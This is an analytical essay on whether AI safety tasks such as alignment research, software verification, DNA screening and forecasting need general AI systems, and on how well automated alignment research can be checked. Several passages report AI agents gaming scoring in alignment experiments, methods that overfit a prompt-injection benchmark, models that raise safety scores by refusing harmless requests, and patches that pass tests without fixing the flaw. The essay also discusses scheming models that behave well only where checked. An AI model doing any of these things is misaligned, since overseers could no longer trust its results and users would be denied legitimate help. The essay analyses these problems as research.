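The survey's broad pattern is more reliable than its ranking, and it favours what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation. Respondents wanted to find out what models can do before relying on them, much as the Singapore contributors did a year later. Forecasting is also one of Forethought's two examples, although the survey's top area concerns AI abilities rather than world events. The survey covered only work on models and their immediate surroundings, so it left out pandemic monitoring, treaty negotiation and the repair of ordinary software.

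O'Brien and colleagues also listed areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million. Several of these concern model security. Access control, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. These ratings support Forethought's case that information security is important, but a small foundation might do better to pay for tests. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with under $10 million start with independent evaluations, and that larger programmes take on security over two to five years.

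That list also includes "iterated distillation and amplification", an approach close to OpenAI's original plan. Developers use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, breaking hard tasks into parts that people or software can judge. Nine respondents gave it an average of 4.00 for importance and 3.22 for tractability. The product is about 12.9, far below the 17 of the area in fifteenth place. The respondents gave those ratings more than a year before Anthropic's agents reduced measurable alignment failures, and might be more optimistic now. The survey asked what an extra $10 million would achieve, and a company that already has a frontier model and the computers to run it may get much further with that sum than an outside group.

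## Whether the top-ranked tasks need general AI systems

The lists tend not to distinguish between three claims about why a task might call for a general system. The first is that no specialised system could do the task. The second is that using a general system takes the least money and time today, counting the time people would need to build an alternative. The third is that a general system is the safest way to do it.

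A company might sort its customers' emails with a general chatbot because it already pays for one, even though a small classifier would do the job. This example supports the cost claim but not the necessity claim, which is false if even one classifier can do the task. The cost claim can stop being true when prices change. The safety claim depends on what else the system can do and what it has access to.

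### What the lists say about the kind of AI

| First-placed task | What the list says about the kind of AI | Claim it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research (Carlsmith) | AI could eventually replace human labour "across the board" | Necessity, if AI does the whole job |
| Automated alignment research (AI companies) | OpenAI's automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher | Cost, since one system does both |
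| Automated alignment research (Forethought) | "Automating research into AI safety", with three example fields | Silent |
| Forecasting (Forethought) | No kind specified, though its examples of improving a tool mostly adapt general models | Cost, by implication |
| Pandemic defence (Buterin) | AI "tools" preferred to autonomous agents, but nothing specific to this task | Silent |
| Finding and repairing software flaws (US government) | "Frontier AI capabilities" for Gold Eagle, no AI required by Directive 26-04 | Cost, by implication |

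Differential technology development has no row because it puts no task first.

The claim that general AI systems are necessary is strongest for alignment research, partly because Carlsmith wants AI to do the whole job, which involves so many kinds of task that any system able to do it would be general by definition. But people could divide the work. One specialised system might search a network for suspicious patterns and another might flag bad behaviour, while researchers decided what the findings meant. Dividing the work would have the serious drawback of losing most of the speed that Carlsmith wants from automation, but because it is possible, the claim applies only to full automation and not to every use of AI in alignment research.

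For software flaws, "frontier" describes how capable a model is, so a frontier model could still be specialised. The government seems to want frontier models because they already exist and are good at the work. Most of Buterin's defences against a pandemic, such as air filters and masks, need no AI once people have made them.

None of the lists argues directly that general systems are safest. Forethought comes closest in preferring scaffolded agents, whose work is easier to read. It also suspects that reinforcement learning on behaviour is more likely to produce "subversive goals" than training that puts no direct pressure on a system's high-level planning. Both points compare kinds of general system, and neither shows that a general system is safer than a narrow program, such as one that can only compare DNA sequences.

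### Four proposals for safer kinds of system

Eric Drexler made the best-known case against assuming that advanced AI must be a single general agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. The report describes "comprehensive AI services", in which developers would build many systems that each provide a limited service. Some of these services would help design, develop and test other AI systems. Together they could eventually do anything people wanted, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own. Drexler also argued that a world with very capable security services could withstand a misaligned superintelligent agent built later.

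One of Drexler's examples was machine translation, which requires broad knowledge of the world but is a limited task, so a system can know a lot without having much freedom to act. It is a weaker example of specialisation now that people routinely translate with general chatbots. Drexler adapted to this in a 2023 essay on what he calls the open agency model, in which general models fill limited roles. One model might propose plans and another criticise them, while people choose among the plans.

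In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have broad abilities but no goals. One part would form theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using it to speed up science, including research on AI safety; to act as a guardrail on other AI systems; and to help people work out whether and how they could build more capable systems safely.

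As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was above a limit that people had set. The limit would have to be very low for a busy agent. If it were 1 in 10,000 and agents proposed a million actions a day, each with a risk just under that, the guardrail would allow all of them and about 100 a day would cause serious harm. Most actions would be much safer than that, but a limit on each action doesn't by itself limit the total risk.

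Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He calls powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties "Tool AI". For instance, a driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous. He wants such tools to help people reason, check information and coordinate, and these safety tasks overlap with Forethought's list. He proposes limits on computing power and strict legal liability to keep developers from combining all three properties.

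ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which the British agency set up with £59 million, relies on checking what an AI system proposes to do. In ARIA's original design, experts would write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen there. An AI system would then have to prove that its proposed actions met the specification, or at least kept the chance of violating it below a stated limit. Advanced general models could help write the mathematics, while a specialised system would be trained to run the grid. The programme's tasks are therefore mostly in infrastructure and other settings where engineers can describe failure precisely.

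Dougherty (2025), who favours this approach, sent *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)* to a mailing list on "guaranteed safe AI" the day Forethought's list came out. He wrote that Forethought's list needed only "a little nudging" to support formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, and quoted its entries on automated safety research and information security. Formal verification suits information security better, because programmers can specify that a program must never write outside its own memory, but nobody has a comparable specification of good alignment research.

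Of the four proposals, only Drexler's original one relies heavily on specialised systems. Bengio's system would be general but not an agent, Aguirre allows a system to be general if it lacks either autonomy or great intelligence, and ARIA would use general systems to prepare specialised ones. Someone who accepts all four arguments could still use a general model for every top-ranked task, as long as the model had little autonomy or its output was strictly checked.

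### Why tools might become agents

The standard objection to such proposals comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. It is partly economic. A tool that gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor whose AI acts directly will be faster and cheaper. An agent can also choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try, and it learns from the results. Gwern argues that this makes agents more intelligent than passive systems, and better even at tasks such as prediction, which seem to require no action.

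Writing proofs shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose an AI system has an independent 5% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt. If it can submit each attempt to a proof checker itself and try again, its chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. It would probably do better than that, since the checker's error messages would help it improve. A tool that waits ten minutes for a person to submit each attempt could take more than eight hours to make 50 attempts.

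Developments since 2016 mostly support Gwern's argument. In 2022, OpenAI hoped that language models with little autonomy could do alignment research, but by 2026 its "intern" was an agent that could work for hours. The companies chose agents even for research on making AI safe, where they had the strongest reason to be cautious.

Still, the proof writer needs very little freedom. It can try thousands of proofs on a computer with no internet connection, where it can only send text to the checker. As Gwern argues, a system benefits from acting and seeing the results, but it can often do so in a closed environment. That works well for proofs but much less well for alignment research, in which an agent may need to train models on the company's own computers.

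Bengio could reply that a guardrail doesn't have to compete with the agents it checks, because its job is to stop bad actions, not to earn money. But an agent's owner would still have to accept the delay these checks cause, even though competitors might refuse it. Aguirre accepts that the market pushes towards autonomous general systems, so he wants laws to restrain it. Tool AI would then depend on governments, as Gwern's argument implies it must.

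Gwern's objection bears much less on specialised systems. A program that controls a power station's cooling can be an agent, choosing actions and learning from them, and still be useless for anything else. The pressure to build systems that act is therefore no evidence that the top-ranked tasks need general ones. General models spread instead because a company can train one and sell it for thousands of uses.

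### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The clearest test of whether a narrow task needs a narrow system comes from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the start-up Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

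The work began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many machine-generated inputs and check for crashes. These tests find many flaws but can only sample the possible inputs, since an input of 100 bytes can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, far more than any computer could try. Anthropic and Theorem therefore turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each statement was that the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof checker, verified them.

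A simplified example shows why trying to prove a program safe also finds its flaws. Suppose a program reads the first byte of a file, treats it as a length *n*, and copies the next *n* bytes into a space that holds 16. To prove that the copy is safe, Claude must show that *n* is never more than 16. But a byte can be as large as 255, so the proof fails, and a file that starts with 17 would make the program write outside the space. If Claude adds a line that rejects any *n* above 16, the proof needs only two cases: either *n* is at most 16 and the bytes fit, or it is larger and the program copies nothing. Fuzz tests would easily find this flaw but might never find one that depends on several unusual values at once.

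Claude's real proofs were far longer. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

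Writing each proof is about as narrow as a task can be, because the proof concerns one program and one property, and the checker either accepts it or doesn't. But a general language model wrote it, and Anthropic also sells that model for writing, research and office work. Funders who want such proofs therefore can't assume that a specialised system should write them, or that one already can, just because the task is narrow.

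The result doesn't establish the necessity claim either. VentureBeat reports that Theorem's own technology uses AI models trained to generate and check proofs, so a more specialised system may be able to do much of the same work. Nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of system on these 239 tests. The evidence for the cost claim is better, because EconoTimes reports that the project took only a few weeks, and it involved varied work besides the proofs. Claude had to understand existing code and repair it. In related experiments that OpenNET describes, it also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard, and wrote an interpreter for part of Python. A team using specialised systems might have needed several of them. But without figures for computing costs, no one can say how much cheaper the general model was.

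People can trust a proof without trusting Claude's motives, because the checker rejects false steps whoever wrote them, but they still need to trust the checker, the statement it checks and the model of the computer. EconoTimes notes that the proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor and don't rule out other bugs. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) or faulty hardware.

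The patches need separate scrutiny. A program that rejects every file never crashes, so an AI system could make a no-crash statement provable by breaking the program. Something similar happens with ordinary tests. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two general models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few patches succeeded. Many protected only some of the vulnerable code, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The flaws were deliberately hard, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the success rate may be much higher on ordinary repairs. But the same kind of model can write proofs reliably and still write unreliable patches,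 because only the proofs have a strict checker.

A general model also has abilities that the task doesn't need. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company treats it as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. When tested as an agent without Anthropic's usual extra safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. A model trained only to write proofs would not help someone make a weapon. But if the general model is already on sale, using it for proofs adds little to that danger.

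### What people still have to specify

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in specifying what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these well has become the bottleneck. For example, a proof that a bank's software never crashes doesn't show that it sends money to the right account. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but their argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

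*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's system of the same name was used to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One agent writes specifications with human guidance. Other agents then work on the proofs autonomously, and Lean accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Apart from Lean itself, people therefore have to trust only about 0.4% of the text. That is still a lot to read. Jason Gross, Theorem's co-founder, told VentureBeat that he wouldn't know how to review 60,000 lines of code.

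One of the properties is forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. To specify this property, the agent and the people guiding it have to understand what Signal's users need as well as what the code does. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, credit Google's general model, although the project's name suggests a specialised system. The arrangement resembles Drexler's open agency more than his original AI services, because it uses general models in limited roles and strictly checks what they produce.

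CPython was harder to specify because Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang had Claude copy each function into Lean line by line and test the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Lean can confirm that a theorem about the copy is true, but the evidence that the copy matches the original comes from the tests and the second agent's judgement. That agent has to understand both languages and look for errors the first agent missed, which is closer to general reasoning than to proof search.

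### Screening DNA orders

The case for specialised systems is much stronger in biology. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. The software runs the same check on every order, has databases to compare against, and must be fast and cheap. A general language model has no obvious advantage at this, and sending customers' confidential designs to an outside model would create a new risk.

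Specialised AI has also made screening harder. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 versions of 72 proteins of concern. The changes were meant to make each protein's sequence look unfamiliar while preserving its function. Several screening programs missed many of the altered versions. After their developers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

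If someone orders 50 such versions and each has an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. But about 48 of the orders would set off alarms, and a supplier that looked at them together would have good reason to refuse all 50. Someone has to notice the pattern, read the customer's explanation and check whether the laboratory exists. A general model could help with that, and could help more if the orders were spread over several suppliers that shared their warnings, as in the clearing house IFP has suggested.

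The study shows that comparing sequences doesn't require a general model, because specialised software already does it. It doesn't prove that specialised systems are better, because it didn't test a general model against the screening programs. Defenders can improve the screening software without waiting for better chatbots, which should be welcome to anyone who wants protection to arrive first.

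### Forecasting the weather and forecasting wars

"AI forecasting" covers tasks that need quite different systems. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in *Nature* in December 2024, is trained on decades of weather records and predicts only the weather, up to 15 days ahead. It was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of the 1,320 measures its developers compared. Weather suits a specialised system because the same physical quantities are measured every day all over the world, so there is plenty of data and every forecast can soon be checked.

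Forethought wants forecasts of new technologies and their consequences, which have none of these advantages. Each question is different, the relevant evidence is in news reports and scientific papers, and the answer may not come for years. Researchers have mostly used general language models for such questions. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system that searched for news, had a language model reason about it and combined several predictions. On their test questions, the system's accuracy came close to that of the average forecast of people on competitive forecasting sites, but was lower overall.

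ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people and models on questions whose answers are not yet known. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that occurs scores 0.3², or 0.09. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. GPT-4.5 was not built for forecasting, so much of the progress had come from general improvements made for reasons other than safety.

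Specialised training can still help. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. It forecast about as accurately as OpenAI's much larger o1. This is evidence against the cost claim, at least for running a trained forecaster. But the small model needed its earlier general training to read and reason about the questions. A funder could make a forecaster that is cheaper or more accurate than the general models of its day, but would have struggled to build one before good general models existed.

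## Whether automated alignment research can be checked

Much alignment research is not as easy to check as a proof or a weather forecast. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith and the AI companies, who put automating this research first.

### Three ways of judging research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
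|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear measurement improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Theories of agency, overall strategies, arguments that a system is safe |

The categories depend on how the work can be checked, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast about superintelligence can also be tested against what happens, but too late to help anyone who has to act on it now.

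Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science because they can use experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. Progress is harder where these are scarce. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for centuries. Philosophers do often agree on which work is good even when they reject its conclusions, and this agreement might be enough to train an AI philosopher, but Carlsmith still finds the amount of disagreement discouraging.

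Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science. It has some advantages over biology, because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Companies also want AI that can do other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems. But mistakes may do more harm in alignment. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe.

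A reader of the essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. A scientist can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer points out in a paper, but can't easily confirm that there are no gaps when the reviewer finds none. The objection doesn't undermine Carlsmith's definition, which concerns how people check research and not what kind of thinking goes into it. It does show that experiments still require judgement, since someone has to decide whether a test measures the right thing. In the same discussion, Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

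### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith wants to automate empirical alignment research first and then use it to help with conceptual alignment research. Large numbers of AI systems would run experiments on ways to evaluate AI systems' work. People could then use the best of these methods to evaluate research on questions that experiments can't settle.

Some of the methods, known as scalable oversight, would help people judge the work itself. AI systems might divide a long argument into smaller parts or debate its weak points in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doesn't know how much this can help. He suspects that untrained online workers couldn't judge a new result in string theory, even if AI systems broke it down and debated it for them. But his plan only requires people to judge work as good as that of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman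 work.

Other methods would help people judge the system that produced the work. Scientists do something similar when they trust a colleague's result partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. Suppose researchers can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would cope with level 3. Researchers could also look inside the model for signs of deception.

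The physics test doesn't work on a model that is scheming (deliberately hiding its aims), because it might behave well only where people can check it. Carlsmith would therefore have the automated researchers spend much of their effort on detecting and preventing scheming. If people had to use potentially scheming AI systems, he would trust those systems more with empirical research than with conceptual research, because people can check empirical results more strictly.

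Carlsmith expects building a safe superintelligence to take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. The argument that this system is safe would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

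### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on a problem that matters for this plan, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system smarter than they are.

The teacher in the experiment had half a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and the student had four billion. The teacher judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student learned from these judgements, including the wrong ones. The researchers then tested the student on examples whose correct answers they knew. If *T* is the teacher's score, *S* is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the score the student would reach by learning from correct answers, then the "performance gap recovered" (PGR)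 is

PGR = (*S* − *T*) / (*C* − *T*)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 75%, but the student would have scored 80% if trained on correct answers, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the researchers' best method would have brought the student to 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

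Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings on a forum. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods the agents found. One of the simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, vague starting point. Without these, they soon converged on similar ideas. They did worse with a fixed workflow, because it kept them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

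The 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were searching for whatever did well on that particular test. In some runs the agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those runs.

Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the best method to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, adjusting its settings but not its design. It scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

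Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The method estimates which of the teacher's judgements are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, but those preferences gave too weak a signal on the production data. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences too crudely. They tried only one method at that scale, so others might still work.

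Anthropic chose this problem because it is "unusually well-suited to automation", with one objective score to improve. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They found the agents' methods much quicker to understand and check than to invent. However, they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify.

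### Ten alignment failures

In August, Anthropic researchers tried a broader set of problems. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to reduce one failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or leaking private information. The revised report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes how five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. It couldn't change the paper after seeing the result, and an AI monitor checked that the code matched the description.

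The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, closes half the gap. They then combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root.

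Suppose one method closes 80%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, while another closes 40% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 54% to 40%. But its geometric mean is about 19%, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01, while the second method's is 40%. If a method doesn't improve the result on one of the benchmarks, or makes it worse, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by doing extremely well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

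The researchers showed why this matters by scoring one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team hadn't seen, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The three results average 20%, but the study's scoring rule gives zero. The method had mostly improved performance on one test without fixing the underlying failure.

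A model can also get a high score by refusing everything. On one benchmark of harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

With several benchmarks, the agents did much better. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The selected methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

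The Petri results also suggest that a higher benchmark score stops being useful at some point. On deception, where 1 is the safest behaviour and 10 the worst, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1 and one near the middle scored 5.4. The winning method did no better than the middle one, scoring 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion because they compared only four methods for each failure. The agents may have been getting better at the benchmarks without making the models safer, or such small models may not have been able to get much safer.

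The check for lost abilities was fairly loose too. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the differences were within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but can't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

### Agents against experienced researchers

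For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. People submitted a written proposal and couldn't improve it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, which makes it look better than it is, because the top score among many methods is usually due partly to luck. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

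The size of the agents' lead over people depends on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six human proposals. Anthropic describes Claude's best method as only 20% better than the best human one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had little to beat.

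The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. This is stronger evidence that the agents don't need human suggestions on such problems, because the agents in both groups could keep improving their methods. But they could also read the published literature, so they were relying on earlier human research. Chen and colleagues would still leave the choice of benchmarks to people.

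In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This experiment is closer to the companies' goal of having each model help align the next. But Sonnet was optimizing for the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been for the small models.

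### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider work that has no such score. They argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the AI researchers aren't scheming.

The argument is about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. A task without clear criteria can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define what a bus looks like, but they can reliably spot one in a photograph. It is much harder to judge what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more powerful successor, and the developer can't check that judgement by giving the successor a chance to cause a catastrophe.

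If developers train an AI to do research using human approval, they penalise the errors that people notice and reward those that people miss. Suppose its work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors, 8 of them remain, along with the 20 that reviewers miss. The work has fewer errors overall, but reviewers now miss 71% of them instead of 20%. They may also trust the work more because they find fewer mistakes.

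Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. AI systems can make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. They can also produce more research than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

Ten correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if people treat them as independent when they aren't. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may together provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Papers written by AI systems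 with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. The four lines of evidence in Anthropic's August risk report could also depend on a shared assumption.

Science normally corrects such errors over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But a company that wrongly judges a powerful AI system safe might release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

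The paper and Carlsmith differ most on this point. Carlsmith hopes that most of the early work can be experimental, and leaves much of the conceptual research for later. Bowkis and colleagues point out that each new generation of automated researchers needs an overall safety assessment before anyone relies on it, so difficult judgements come up from the start. Carlsmith accepts that these assessments are partly conceptual, but thinks people may be able to make the early ones without much AI help.

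### Generalisation and scalable oversight

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both also in Carlsmith's plan. One is to train research AIs on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over (generalising) to tasks that people can't. For instance, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn the wrong skill. The developer also can't confirm that the skill has carried over without some way of judging the new tests. A good theory of how models generalise, which Pachocki says is missing, would solve this.

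The other remedy is scalable oversight. Dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions helps if each is easier to judge than the whole. Some would still be hard, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a normal one. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle answers that are uncertain and depend on each other. A debate between two AI systems may settle whether one step in a proof is valid, but it is less clear how it would determine how much evidence ten overlapping papers provide together.

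### How far the experiments answer the argument

The experiments show that AI agents can do useful alignment research when a good score exists. Bowkis and colleagues don't deny this, and Chen and colleagues cite the Bowkis paper as a reason for choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. The August study therefore mostly avoids the problem. Its researchers also accept that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve.

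The study gives some support to both sides. The prompt-injection method that closed 70.9% of the gap would have looked like a success on that benchmark alone, which is the kind of error Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. But the researchers caught the problem with other tests, so independent checks can work even when agents are trying hard to raise a score. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a system smarter than people would remain safe once it had a real chance to take power.

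The April experiment bears more directly on generalisation, since its student learned to do much better than its flawed teacher. However, the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they knew the correct answers. People would most need such a method for problems whose answers they don't know, and they would then have to trust that a method developed elsewhere still worked. The results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 show that this isn't yet a safe assumption. People may also be worse teachers than the small model was if their mistakes are consistent, because a student can learn a consistent mistake as if it were correct.

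Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would test their argument more directly. In one, non-experts would use AI help to judge work that experts can already judge reliably, and researchers would measure how often the help misled the non-experts. In another, AI agents would take over the notes and code of a finished research project whose results they hadn't seen in training, and researchers would compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. Agents could also predict events that depend on each other, which would test whether they can combine overlapping evidence.

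Until such experiments succeed, the evidence supports giving agents work on failures that people can measure in several independent ways, but not letting them decide whether a new model is safe to release. When agents produce more research, people also have more evidence to weigh and more tests to design, and METR's experience suggests that AI isn't yet much help with designing tests.

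## Whether targeted effort makes protective tools arrive sooner

A funder could ease the shortage of good tests by paying people to write them. All the lists make a similar assumption, that deliberate work can make protective tools available earlier. Forethought explains in most detail how this might happen, but it doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades.

### Four ways to speed up an application

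Developers of an AI system that helps two parties negotiate need data to train it and a way to grade it. A funder could collect records of real negotiations, or pay for a benchmark that scores each proposed deal by how much both sides gain. Benchmarks give developers a target and also allow a system to learn automatically, as AlphaGo learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data directly.

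The funder could also pay for scaffolding around a general model, or for training that model further on negotiations.

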